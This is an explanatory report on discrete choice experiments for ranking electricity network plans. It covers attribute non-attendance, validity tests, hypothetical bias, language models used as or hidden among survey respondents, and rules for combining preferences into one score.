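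Looking at an attribute is an imperfect sign of considering it. A respondent may look at the gap and decide that it doesn't matter, or glance at the bill once and remember it. Researchers also have to decide how much looking is enough. Lew and Whitehead list studies that required one fixation, two fixations, a tenth of the time spent on the task, or durations of up to two seconds, and the estimated share of people who ignored an attribute depended on the rule. In one of these studies, attributes that people hadn't looked at still had some influence on their choices. The equipment generally requires a laboratory, which rules it out for a survey of several hundred households, but the planner could use it with a dozen people to improve the layout of her table.

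### How common it is

Whichever method researchers use, they usually find that many respondents ignored at least one attribute. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites a review of 32 studies that focused on the problem. On average, 47 percent of respondents considered every attribute, 42 percent ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30 percent ignored cost. The share who ignored cost ranged from 0 to 78 percent, so the average is a poor guide to any particular survey. Researchers may also be more likely to study the problem where they expect to find it.

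Most researchers don't check whether respondents ignored attributes. Hindsley and colleagues reviewed 70 choice experiments published between 2021 and 2025 in six leading journals of environmental and resource economics. They report that three-quarters never mention the problem, although their table gives 48 of 70, or 69 percent. Only two studies made it a main part of the analysis.

They then re-analyzed two older surveys, using a simple model with two classes of respondents, those who consider every attribute and those who ignore them all. The first survey asked Florida residents to choose between plans for restoring Sarasota Bay, paid for by a one-time tax. The second asked anglers to choose between charter fishing trips with different fees and catch limits.

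| | Sarasota Bay | Charter fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 906 | 485 |
| Class that ignores everything | About 25% | 45% |
| Increase in the size of the cost coefficient | 50% | 57% |
| Effect on willingness to pay | All five values fall, by 15 to 20% | Four of seven values rise, by 14 to 38%; three fall |

Correcting for inattention increased the cost coefficient in both surveys, which by itself would lower every willingness-to-pay estimate. But in the fishing survey, some other coefficients grew even more. The coefficient for a captain with a known reputation more than doubled, so willingness to pay for such a captain rose from $372 to $513 a trip. A planner therefore can't correct for inattention by reducing all her estimates by a fixed percentage.

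The Sarasota results are also less certain than they appear from the percentages. The estimated value of restoring an acre of wetland a year fell from $23.19 to $18.45, a change smaller than the standard error of the original estimate ($6.46). Because people in the second class ignore every attribute, the model can't show how many people ignored the tax in particular. Hindsley and colleagues present these models as a first step and don't claim they are the best possible.

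### Different dollar values, similar predictions

In *Accounting for Attribute Non-Attendance in Three Previously-Published Choice Studies of Coastal Resources*, Petrolia and Hwang re-analyzed their own earlier work to account for attributes that respondents ignored. Estimates of willingness to pay changed, but in no consistent direction, and the correction wasn't always warranted. Where it improved the fit, the main benefit was greater precision.

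*Investigating the Effect of Attribute Non‐Attendance in Different Elicitation Formats* (Yangui, Akaichi and Gil, 2025) compared a hypothetical survey with three surveys whose answers had real consequences. Accounting for the attributes people said they had ignored improved model fit and significantly changed estimates of willingness to pay, whether people reported this after each task or at the end. It did not substantially improve predictions of choices outside the sample.

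Suppose again that 30 percent of people in the planner's example ignore the bill. Between Plans A and C, 53.7 percent of those who read the bill choose Plan A, as do 43.8 percent of those who ignore it, for an overall share of about 51 percent. The pooled formula, with its bill coefficient of −0.07, also predicts about 51 percent, but its value for an hour of outage is 43 percent too high. A planner who tests her model only on its predictions could easily miss this error.

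The evidence on prediction is mixed. Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2022), in *When Zeros Count*, compared models on ten datasets and found that failing to account for non-attendance often made predictions for new data worse. Their models also allowed tastes to vary between people. It may matter whether a correction relies on people's choices or on what they say they ignored.

### Inattention or indifference

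Critics of the inferred methods argue that many supposed non-attenders just don't care much about the attribute. An equality-constrained model restricts each coefficient to either zero or a single common value. Someone with a weak preference fits neither but may be closer to zero, and so be classed as ignoring the attribute.

The planner's two classes show how large the error could be. Their coefficients for the fairness gap are −0.01 for 60 percent of people and −0.11 for the rest, so nobody ignores the gap. If she instead assumes that some people have a coefficient of zero and everyone else shares one value, the closest match to the same average and spread puts 49 percent at zero and the rest at −0.098, and she would wrongly conclude that about half the public had ignored the gap.

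Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues found the same problem in real data from surveys of British commuters (*It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, 2013). They analyzed the data first with the usual model and then with one in which people either ignored an attribute or had a coefficient for it drawn from a continuous distribution. The table shows the share who appeared to ignore some of the attributes.

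| Attribute | Zero or one common value | Zero or a range of values |
|---|---|---|
| First survey (368 people): fare | 44% | 0% |
| First survey: travel time | 53% | 0% |
| First survey: crowding | 79% | 0% |
| First survey: text messages about delays | 76% | 60% |
| Second survey (996 people): fare | 39% | 16% |
| Second survey: travel time | 42% | 11% |
| Second survey: free wifi | 94% | 80% |

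They also fitted a model with two freely estimated values for each coefficient. In the first survey, about half the commuters were roughly one-fourteenth as sensitive to the fare as the others, but their coefficient was clearly not zero. The rates in the last column remain high for text messages and wifi, which is easier to believe because many commuters have no use for either.

The flexible model can err in the other direction. Hess and colleagues used lognormal distributions, which can place many people close to zero, so some commuters who ignored the fare may be classed as caring very little about it. They acknowledge that some risk of confusion remains. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, a similar model greatly reduced the estimated rates of non-attendance but didn't eliminate them. The same objection applies to Hindsley and colleagues' re-analyses,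 which don't allow for differences in taste among people who pay attention. They accept that weak preferences and non-attendance can be confused, and suggest combining latent classes with a mixed logit where this is a concern.

Better models can distinguish attributes that respondents gave little weight from those they gave none, but they can't explain why respondents gave an attribute no weight. To find out, researchers have to talk to people. In *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment*, which used interviews and thinking aloud, 16 participants consistently traded off fewer than three attributes. Nine said that only those attributes mattered to them. The other seven found it too hard to weigh more at once or didn't understand some of the attributes, and a few of these seemed not to understand the exercise at all. Sixteen people are too few to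 estimate a rate, but both explanations were common among them.

The study of health service managers examined less directly why respondents ignore attributes. The managers chose between support services for dealing with doctors whose performance had caused concern. If people ignore attributes to save effort, those who already know the services should ignore fewer, because the choices are easier for them. But only 5 percent of the managers who had used the provider considered every attribute, compared with 17 percent of those who hadn't. Experienced managers were also three times as likely to ignore the advice service (37 percent against 12), and in earlier discussion groups some managers had described its advice as unhelpful. The researchers conclude that the difference reflects preferences. That seems right for this group, though experienced managers may also have relied on routines. It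 may not hold for most households, which are far less used to such decisions.

### What to do with people who ignored fairness

A value model needs a number for everyone, including people who skipped the gap. Suppose 40 percent of the planner's respondents ignored it and the rest have a coefficient of −0.083, which keeps the average at −0.05. Everyone read the bill. She has two ways to calculate the value of an hour off the gap:

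- If the 40 percent don't care about the gap, she should count them as zero. The value is 0.6 × 0.083 / 0.10 = $0.50.
- If they care as much as everyone else but were saving effort, she should impute the others' coefficient to them. The value is 0.083 / 0.10 = $0.83.

Plan A ranks first under the lower value and Plan C under the higher one, because their order reverses at $0.80. In the managers' study, the same pair of assumptions changed the total value of a support package by a factor of 1.08 to 1.30. The factor here is 1.67, because so many people ignored one attribute while nobody ignored the bill.

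Assuming that everyone who ignored fairness gives it zero weight treats confused respondents as if they didn't care about it, and the people most likely to be confused may not be a random part of the public. Imputing a weight gives people a preference they never expressed, which is hard to defend to a customer who deliberately disregarded the fairness gap. It also assumes that attentive and inattentive people would have the same tastes, which nobody can check from the choices alone.

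Setting the bill coefficient to zero doesn't work for people who ignored the bill because, as Hess and colleagues point out, a zero cost coefficient implies infinite willingness to pay for everything else. Researchers usually leave these people out of the willingness-to-pay calculation or give them the values of those who did read the bill. Some instead count their willingness to pay as zero, which is very different from giving them a bill coefficient of zero. The planner has to state which method she used, since the choice could change the result by more than the sampling error.

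Asking respondents again is better than making either assumption, if the budget allows it. In *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences*, a study of livestock markets, researchers reminded respondents partway through to consider all the attributes. In a model that allowed people to ignore pairs of attributes, the share who considered every attribute rose from 6 to 18 percent, and the share who ignored the market fee fell from 83 to 71 percent, so most people still ignored the fee after the reminder. Practice may explain part of the change, and these estimates come from the kind of model that Hess and colleagues criticize.

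The planner could therefore follow her eight tasks with a direct question about what people ignored and why. Anyone who reports ignoring the gap would then get three more tasks in which the gap differs widely between options, such as one hour against eight, and its row is highlighted. Highlighting the row may exaggerate the gap's importance, so these tasks should come last, where they can't influence the main answers. Some respondents who did consider the gap should also get these tasks, so that the planner can estimate how much importance the highlighting adds.

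If people still disregard the gap and say that it doesn't matter to them, the value model should give it zero weight for them. If they begin to respond to it, she can use their new answers, adjusted for the effect of the highlighting. For people who say the tasks were too difficult, she should calculate the score both ways. If the choice between Plans A and C depends only on how she treats this last group, she needs a clearer survey before she can rank the two plans.

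## Testing whether the answers can be trusted

Respondents who read every row of a choice task can still answer carelessly, or choose a plan they would never pay for. Checks inside the survey can reveal some careless answers. To learn whether stated choices match real ones, researchers need to compare them with evidence from outside the survey, such as actual payments.

### Consistency within the survey

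The two most common checks are a repeated task and a task with an obviously worse option, according to *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*. The planner could show the choice between Plans A and C twice. If her formula is right and its randomness comes from respondents wavering, each respondent picks Plan A with probability 0.537 each time and gives the same answer twice with probability 0.537² + 0.463², or about 50 percent. Someone clicking at random also repeats an answer half the time, so repeating a choice this close can't identify careless respondents.

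Repeating a pair with a clear favorite works better, but people may still change their answer. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on choice experiments, notes that answering a repeated question differently does not violate random utility theory. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* compared tests across 55 datasets and found the most failures on the repeated task.

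In a dominance test, respondents choose between two plans, one of which is worse on every attribute. Suppose the planner offers one plan with a $2 bill rise, a one-hour outage and a one-hour gap, and another with an $8 rise, a five-hour outage and an eight-hour gap. Under her formula, 15 percent of attentive respondents will choose the worse plan. If a tenth of her sample clicks at random, half of those people will pass, and almost three-quarters of those who fail will be attentive.

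The formula probably overstates these mistakes, because an obviously worse plan is easy to spot. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3 and 8 percent of each group of students chose the dominated option, and the researchers kept those students in the analysis. But even if only 5 percent of attentive people failed, they would make up nearly half of all failures. Many researchers still exclude people who fail. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* found that 28 of 112 experiments included a dominance test, and that 46 percent of those 28 excluded participants who failed it.

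Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. With the planner's three plans, about a quarter of attentive respondents would give circular preferences just from wavering, the same share as among people who click at random. Only three of the 55 datasets included a transitivity test. None had failures, but three datasets are too few to show much.

Researchers can test the model by having it predict the answers to a held-out task, which they left out of the estimation. In the Ugandan study, the predictions were within about six percentage points. An error of that size may be too large for the planner. Suppose she holds out a task that offers eight hours off the gap for $4. Her formula predicts that 50 percent will accept if an hour of gap is worth $0.50, and 56 percent if it is worth $0.80. The choice between Plans A and C depends on which value is right,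 and a six-point error is as large as the difference between the two predictions.

In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) gave 201 people a health survey with 12 ordinary choice tasks and two test tasks, and asked those who failed a test why. Thirty-four people failed at least one test, and between 38 and 42 percent of those who failed gave reasons other than ignoring attributes or using shortcuts. The researchers recommend treating a failure as an unexpected answer that deserves further questions. They also warn against using a fixed cutoff to decide that one attribute dominates a person's choices. In their model, a respondent had to favor the same attribute in 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the attribute, to have a 50 percent chance of belonging to the class dominated by that attribute.

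More instruction might prevent some failures, but it can also change the answers. *Guidance or Misdirection* cites evidence that practice tasks can anchor people on the first levels they see and shift their willingness to pay. The planner should therefore keep the training short, ask people about surprising answers, and estimate her model with and without those who fail.

### Whether people pay more for more

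Economic theory predicts that people will pay more for a larger improvement, though not necessarily in proportion. Researchers call this sensitivity to scope. Meles, Lokina and colleagues (2023), in *Stated Preferences with Survey Consequentiality and Outcome Uncertainty*, surveyed 1,004 small firms in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, about power outages. They calculated what firms would pay per kilowatt-hour for three improvements, each with a day's notice of outages. The last column leaves out a constant that represents a liking for any change from the current service.

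| Improvement | Outages a month | Length of each (hours) | Hours avoided a month | Total value (shillings) | Value without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.5 | – | – | – |
| Small | 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 677 | 102 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 724 | 150 |
| Large | 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 757 | 182 |

The large improvement avoids 73 percent more hours than the small one, but its total value is only 12 percent higher, because most of that value is a constant of 574 shillings that is the same for every new plan. The constant is almost ten times the largest price increase in the survey, 60 shillings, and it is negative in a plain logit. Meles and colleagues interpret it as discontent with the electricity company. Whatever the cause, a decision about whether to build anything shouldn't rest on such an unstable number. It matters less for ranking new plans against one another, because it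 cancels out.

Without the constant, the values rise with the size of the improvement. This test is fairly easy to pass, because each firm saw the different amounts side by side and could make its answers consistent. A harder test is to show different ranges to different people. For example, the planner could show half her sample gaps from 0 to 8 hours and the other half gaps from 0 to 4 hours. Earlier experiments on bail and loans suggest that people judge a number partly by its place in the range. If they judged it entirely that way, the second group would value an hour of gap at $1 instead of $0.50, and Plan C would overtake Plan A because of how she set up the survey.

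### Stated and real payments

Hypothetical bias is the difference between people's choices in a survey and their choices when the consequences are real. Researchers have measured it many times, mostly by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Among the reviews below, Kanya and colleagues (2019) found the largest average overstatement. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers contingent valuation, the direct-question method that the Australian regulator also uses. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) studied consumer goods.

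| Review | Evidence | Stated amount compared with real amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 comparisons from 50 papers | 3.2 times on average, ranging from 0.7 to 11.8 |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 462 observations from 87 studies | About 2 times |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 comparisons from 77 studies | 1.21 times |

The reviews disagree about whether choice experiments reduce overstatement. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, found that choice experiments reduce it, and that warning people about it and asking them afterwards how certain they are also help. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which include choice experiments, produce more overstatement than direct questions.

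Where hypothetical bias occurs matters as much as its average size. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that tested for it. Seven of ten health studies found little or none, 11 of 18 consumer studies found strong evidence of it, and 12 of 14 transport studies found a significant bias. In many of the studies, people overstated how often they would buy or how much they would pay in total, but not how much they valued one attribute relative to another. In an experiment on beef, for example, hypothetical buyers bought too many steaks but put about the right value on differences between steaks.

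Health studies show the same tendency to say yes. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten studies that compared predictions with real choices. The models correctly identified 89 percent of the people who took up an option but only 52 percent of those who didn't. If 50 of 100 people accept a treatment, models with these rates would predict about 68.

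This helps a planner who only ranks plans, because her ranking depends on the trade-offs. Trade-offs involving the fairness gap may be an exception. Haghani and colleagues describe two experiments by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter in which people overstated the value of contributing to a wildlife campaign but not the value of a voucher for themselves, perhaps because generous answers support a good self-image. Narrowing the gap is also a moral cause, so people may exaggerate its value more than they exaggerate the value of their own supply.

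Bias can also make stated values too low. Several transport studies found that people pay more to save time than they say they will. In one laboratory experiment, the stated value of avoiding an unexpected wait was 70 percent of the real one.

Real payments would be hard to arrange for the fairness gap. The planner could give people $20 and let them donate some of it to repairs in badly served districts, as environmental researchers often do for other causes. But people who enjoy giving may donate more than they would accept on a compulsory bill. Electricity connections are easier to test, since households either sign up or don't. According to slides from ESMAP, the World Bank's energy program, carefully designed surveys track actual take-up well.

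### Whether respondents think their answers count

People may answer more honestly if they believe the results will affect what the company builds and what they pay. Researchers call this belief consequentiality. Haghani and colleagues cite work by Vossler and colleagues, who concluded that people can answer hypothetical questions truthfully if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

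Meles and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning Tanzanian firms to three versions of the survey. Each firm chose five times between the current service and two improved ones.

- In the standard version, 409 firms saw fixed outcomes.
- In the letter version, interviewers first showed 295 firms a letter from the state electricity company, TANESCO, promising to consider the results in future policy.
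- In the uncertain version, 300 firms saw outages whose length could vary. Instead of lasting one hour, an outage had an 80 percent chance of lasting half an hour and a 20 percent chance of lasting three. The average was still one hour.

Firms that saw the letter were more sensitive to cost. They would pay 7 shillings less for a day's notice of an outage than the standard group, which would pay 55 shillings. The total value of the small improvement fell by 2 shillings out of 677, and Meles and colleagues conclude that the letter made no significant difference overall. However, the standard error of that difference is 73 shillings, so the letter could have changed the total by about a fifth in either direction.

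The letter also barely changed what firms believed. Average agreement that the improvements would happen rose from 3.65 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, and belief that TANESCO would take the answers into account didn't rise. Even the standard version told firms that the company would act only with majority support, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people think a survey is pointless.

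Uncertainty had a clearer effect. The coefficient on the length of outages went from −0.10 to −1.17, and the one on advance notice roughly doubled, from 1.20 to 2.56. The coefficient on the number of outages hardly changed, so a change in scale can't explain the other two changes. Firms seem to have worried more about a long outage than they welcomed the chance of a short one, and to have wanted a warning in case of a long one.

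The estimates of willingness to pay don't show this change in the value of outage length, but that may be an artifact of how they were calculated. Meles and colleagues derived each firm's value from a model that pooled all three groups. In that model, the value of an hour barely varied, so the individual estimates could hardly differ between the groups.

The planner's draft task presents "3 hours" as a certainty. If the true figure could be anywhere from one hour to five, respondents may value the plan less than her formula suggests, so some tasks should show the range. If the network company will use the results, she should also tell respondents that and ask afterward whether they believed it.

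### Swing weighting as a second method

Another way to test a result is to measure the same preferences with a second method. In swing weighting, respondents rate how much it matters to move each attribute from its worst level to its best. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) had 459 Dutch people with diabetes complete both a choice experiment and a swing-weighting exercise about blood sugar monitors, in random order.

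The choice experiment had 12 tasks per person. For the swing weighting, respondents ranked seven improvements, then gave the top-ranked one 100 points and each of the others up to 100. The table shows each attribute's share of total importance. For the choice experiment, the shares come from the difference between each attribute's best and worst coefficients.

| Attribute | Choice experiment | Swing weighting |
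|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost (€250 to €25) | 53% | 17% |
| Precision | 15% | 16% |
| Skin irritation | 11% | 12% |
| Number of finger pricks | 9% | 15% |
| Effort | 5% | 13% |
| Alarms | 4% | 12% |
| Type of information | 4% | 14% |

Cost ranked first and precision second in both methods. But the most important attribute counted 14.9 times as much as the least important in the choice experiment, and only 1.4 times as much in the swing weighting. Whichello and colleagues suggest that high scores were too easy to give, because respondents could raise one without lowering another. More than 55 percent of respondents gave at least two attributes the same number of points.

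Disagreement between people probably explains much of the evenness too. Whichello and colleagues also calculated weights from the rankings alone, using a formula that gives a person's first choice 37 percent and the seventh 2 percent, but the average weights ranged only from 11 to 18 percent. People must have ranked the attributes in very different orders, whether from real differences in taste or from carelessness.

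Respondents found the choice experiment easier to understand than the swing weighting, rating it 4.71 compared with 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 6. Fewer also dropped out during the choice experiment (101 compared with 165).

Equal weights would still favor one of the planner's options. If people gave equal points to cutting the bill rise from $10 to zero, the outage from five hours to one, and the gap from eight hours to zero, an eight-hour change in the gap would be worth $10, or $1.25 an hour, which is enough to put Plan C first. Swing weighting is still a useful check on the order of people's priorities, but she shouldn't average its weights with those from the choice experiment.

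### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can answer a thousand choice tasks in minutes, so researchers may want to use one in place of human respondents. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They fitted a logit to each model's answers and compared the results with those of a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel.

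The answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B implied meaningful dollar values, though these were generally higher than the guests' values. Four smaller models were unusable because they tended to pick whichever room came first, and some of their answers implied a preference for higher prices.

The models' willingness to pay also depended on the prompt. It rose when the prompt described the user as a business traveler or included past choices of expensive rooms, and fell when the prompt described a student on a budget or included past choices of cheap rooms. Reusens and colleagues asked the models to choose on a user's behalf, not to imitate the public, so their results don't directly test how well models can replace a sample of people. But they cite an earlier study by Brand and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's willingness to pay was in line with people's, and additional training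 brought it closer.

The dependence on the prompt is a serious problem for the planner because, to reproduce her two classes of customers, she would have to tell the model how many people care about the gap, which is what she wants to find out. More answers wouldn't help. Reusens and colleagues treat all 240 choices as coming from one decision-maker, so a small standard error would mean only that she had measured the model precisely. She can use a language model to find confusing wording or test her software, but it shouldn't supply the coefficients.

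### Language models hidden in the panel

A paid respondent can also hand the survey to a language model without telling anyone. Some panel members have little reason to take care. In *Do people have differing motivations for participating in a stated-preference study*, Hollin, Janssen and colleagues (2021) asked 629 members of an American online panel which of two studies was better. About 24 percent were in a class that cared mostly about payment and time, and they finished in 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.0 for the others. These respondents have the most to gain from using a language model, though the study doesn't show that they would.

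Suppose a model produces 20 percent of the planner's answers. Its answers imply that an hour of gap is worth $2, and their bill coefficient is the same as in people's answers. The average gap coefficient becomes 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × (−0.20) = −0.08, so an hour of gap appears to be worth $0.80, and Plan C ties with Plan A.

The usual tests could increase the share of responses that come from models. A capable model should rarely choose a dominated plan. If 15 percent of the human respondents failed the dominance test and no models did, removing the failures would raise the models' share of the sample from 20 to 23 percent. Randomizing the order of the plans would expose a small model that always picks the first one, but not a more capable model. A minimum response time would catch a fast program, but also many people who read quickly.

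The planner can reduce the risk by recruiting from the network's customer list instead of an open panel. She could also interview a random subsample in person, as Meles and colleagues did with all their firms. If the interviews and the online answers give different values for the gap, the cause might be online respondents secretly using language models or interviewees trying to please the interviewer. She shouldn't use the online results until she knows which.

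### When to stop and when to widen the margin

The planner should leave the survey out of the score if a test shows that the coefficients don't measure the trade-off at all, or that the ranking depends on how she ran the survey. If the trade-off is real but its size is uncertain, she can use the estimates with a wider margin of error.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The bill coefficient is near zero or has the wrong sign | Stop, because there are no usable dollar values |
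| Changing the range of levels reverses the ranking | Stop and redesign the tasks |
| The held-out prediction misses by enough to reverse the ranking | Stop and revise the model |
| Interviews and online answers give different rankings | Stop until the cause is clear |
| Some people fail repeated or dominance tests | Estimate with and without them |
| Many people doubt that their answers matter | Widen the margin |
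| Swing weighting gives the same order but more even weights | Widen the margin |
| No real payments exist for comparison | Widen the margin, especially for fairness |

The planner can take a margin of error for hypothetical bias from earlier research. If people overstate the value of the gap by a factor of 3.2, her $0.50 figure falls to $0.16. If they state only 70 percent of the real value, it rises to $0.71. Plan A beats Plan C across this range.

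Her conclusion is less secure if she starts from $1.14, the average of what individuals in the two latent classes would pay. Plan C ranks first at that value, but Plan A would rank first again if people had overstated what they would pay by a factor of just over 1.4. The reviews report average factors both above and below that, so she can't tell which plan is better from the existing evidence on hypothetical bias.

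## Combining people's preferences into one score

Suppose the survey passes every test and the planner trusts the coefficients of both latent classes. She still can't rank the plans, because 60 percent of her customers put Plan A first and 40 percent put Plan C first. To get a single score, she has to decide how much each person's preferences count, and the choice tasks included no questions about that.

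### Two averages, two winners

The planner could average the two classes' utilities, weighted by class size. Before averaging, she could also convert each class's utilities into dollars by dividing them by the absolute value of that class's bill coefficient (0.14 for class 1 and 0.04 for class 2).

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, class 1 (60%) | −1.22 | −1.32 | −1.73 |
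| Utility, class 2 (40%) | −1.42 | −1.52 | −1.03 |
| **Average utility** | **−1.30** | −1.40 | −1.45 |
| Dollars a month, class 1 | −8.71 | −9.43 | −12.36 |
| Dollars a month, class 2 | −35.50 | −38.00 | −25.75 |
| **Average dollars** | −19.43 | −20.86 | **−17.71** |

Plan A has the highest average utility and Plan C has the highest average dollar value, although both rows describe the same people with the same tastes. Moving from A to C lowers utility by 0.51 units for each member of class 1 and raises it by 0.39 units for each member of class 2. Class 1 is larger, so average utility falls by 0.15 units. In dollars, the move costs each member of class 1 $3.64 and is worth $9.75 to each member of class 2, so the average rises by $1.71.

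Converting utility to dollars gives more weight to people who care less about the size of their bill. The conversion divides utility by 0.14 in class 1 and by 0.04 in class 2, so one unit of utility in class 2 counts 3.5 times as much as one unit in class 1. Plan C scores higher than Plan A once that ratio exceeds 1.96.

### Why utilities are hard to add

Average utility depends on the scale of people's coefficients, so it gives more influence to those who answer more consistently, which is hard to defend as a principle of fairness. If the members of class 2 made the same trade-offs but answered twice as consistently, all their coefficients would double. Plan A would then average −1.87 and Plan C −1.86, so Plan C would win.

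People's choices show their own trade-offs, but not whether an hour without power is worse for one household than for its neighbor. To add up people's utilities, the planner must make a further assumption, such as that people who answer equally consistently feel equally strongly. Adding dollar values requires assuming that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

Economists have long disagreed about whether any such assumption is legitimate. Manski recalls that Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, but accepted the utilitarian starting point in a 1978 paper. John Harsanyi tried to justify the average with a thought experiment in which people don't know which position in society they will occupy. He argued that they would treat every position as equally likely and so choose the policy with the highest average utility. John Rawls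 imagined a similar situation but concluded that people would protect the worst-off. Manski reports that Arrow doubted both answers because nobody knows other people's welfare well enough to apply such a principle. In the planner's case, someone who might end up in either class would still have to compare a bad outcome in class 1 with a bad outcome in class 2.

### Income weights

If people in class 2 mind the bill less because they are richer, averaging in dollars favors the rich. In the British electricity survey that Richter and Weeks analyzed, the bill coefficient was about 6.5 times as large for customers with the lowest incomes as for those with the highest. An unweighted sum of dollars would therefore give the richest customers' utility about 6.5 times as much weight as the poorest customers'.

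Income weights correct for this by giving more weight to a poorer person's dollar. A simple version divides each person's dollars by their income. Averaged over all households, moving from Plan A to Plan C costs class 1 $2.19 and benefits class 2 by $3.90. If the average income in class 2 is more than 3.90 / 2.19 = 1.78 times that in class 1, the weighted loss exceeds the weighted gain, and Plan A scores higher than Plan C.

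Income weights have a weakness, because income may not be the reason for the low bill coefficient. Some members of class 2 may have skipped the bill row, and others may care a lot about the network. Weighting by the coefficient itself would treat them all as rich. Weighting by recorded income avoids that mistake, but the planner has to choose how steeply the weight falls as income rises, and she can't learn that from the survey.

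Some economists would leave the dollars unweighted and ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers, a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Plan C passes this test. If each household in class 2 paid $5.46 more a month and the company gave each household in class 1 $3.64 of relief, nobody in class 1 would be worse off than under Plan A, and class 2 would still gain. But the company can't arrange these transfers because it doesn't know which class a household belongs to, so passing the test does little for the 60 percent who lose.

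### Votes, the worst-off and minimum standards

A majority vote doesn't require comparing people's utilities. Plan A beats Plan B unanimously and Plan C by 60 to 40. Equal votes are easy to explain and don't depend on income or on how consistently people answer. But they ignore how strong people's preferences are, so a majority that would lose $1 can outvote a minority that would gain $100.

Adding the option of no new plan changes the result of the vote. Today's network has a utility of −1.08 for class 1, higher than that of any of the three plans, so the majority would vote to keep it. Plan A would still have the highest average utility.

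A worst-off rule picks the plan whose worst-off class does best. In utility, the lowest class scores are −1.42 for Plan A, −1.52 for Plan B and −1.73 for Plan C, so the rule picks Plan A. In dollars, class 2 is the worst-off class under every plan, and the rule picks Plan C, where class 2 scores −$25.75. The choice also depends on the starting point. If the planner measures each class's change from today, class 1 does worst in both units, and Plan A is the best of the three because it costs class 1 only $1 a month.

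Manski notes that Rawls applied his rule only to what he called primary goods, not to utility. The planner could likewise compare hours of supply instead of utilities. Plan C would then rank first, because the worst-served districts lose four hours a year under it and nine or ten under the others, but this version leaves out the household that can't afford another $8 a month. Any worst-off rule also leaves out everyone above the bottom, so a planner following it would accept a large loss to most people for a tiny gain to a few.

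| Rule | Best of the three plans | Best if "no new plan" is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | A | A |
| Average dollars | C | C |
| Majority vote | A | No new plan |
| Worst-off class, utility | A | A |
| Worst-off class, dollars | C | C |
| Worst-off class, change from today | A | No new plan |
| Fewest hours lost in the worst-served tenth | C | C |

Fixed minimum standards remove plans before any scoring. If no district may lose more than eight hours a year on average, the standard excludes Plans A and B. Manski finds a similar idea in public economics, where some writers treat equal treatment as a limit on the policies a government may consider rather than as one goal among several. A standard protects people whose willingness to pay is low, and it is easy to audit. But it excludes a plan with 8.1 hours and allows one with eight, however much the second costs, and someone still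 has to choose the limit.

The planner must also decide whether to count a person's concern for others. Most of class 2 lives outside the worst-served districts, so much of the value they put on the gap concerns other people's outages. Manski quotes Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that economists usually leave out such feelings so that the distribution of resources doesn't depend on who attracts goodwill or malice. Manski would count them because they are among the preferences people hold. If the planner leaves them out, she needs another way to value the hours in the worst-served districts, such as what the households there would pay.

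Statistics cannot settle any of these decisions. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the weights given to different groups should be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advice. For the network, that could mean showing the table to a panel of customers before anyone knows which plan each rule would favor in the next investment round.

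### When strength in one area can't excuse weakness in another

All the scores so far are additive, so a low enough bill can make up for any outage, which people may not accept. Bergup, Finke and colleagues tested this assumption in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), while planning the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. They used a computer model to generate 691 designs costing up to 30 percent more than the cheapest. The designs differed on 11 attributes, including running costs, land use and exposure to energy prices. In interviews, 11 stakeholders, including managers, students, staff and the building owner, weighted the attributes. The interviewers also asked them whether hypothetical designs with different strengths were equally good overall.

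The stakeholders largely rejected the additive model. Bergup and colleagues therefore used a power mean:

score = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + …)^(1/γ)

Each v is the rating of one attribute, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights w sum to 1. With γ = 1, the score is additive. As γ falls, a poor rating on one attribute lowers the score more. The paper uses γ = 0.2.

The planner can see the effect by rating her plans over the ranges in her survey. Plan A scores 0.6 on the bill, 0.5 on the outage and 0.25 on the gap. Plan B scores 0.4, 0.75 and 0, and Plan C scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.875. Her original coefficients give weights of 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18.

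| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (γ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Low compensation (γ = 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

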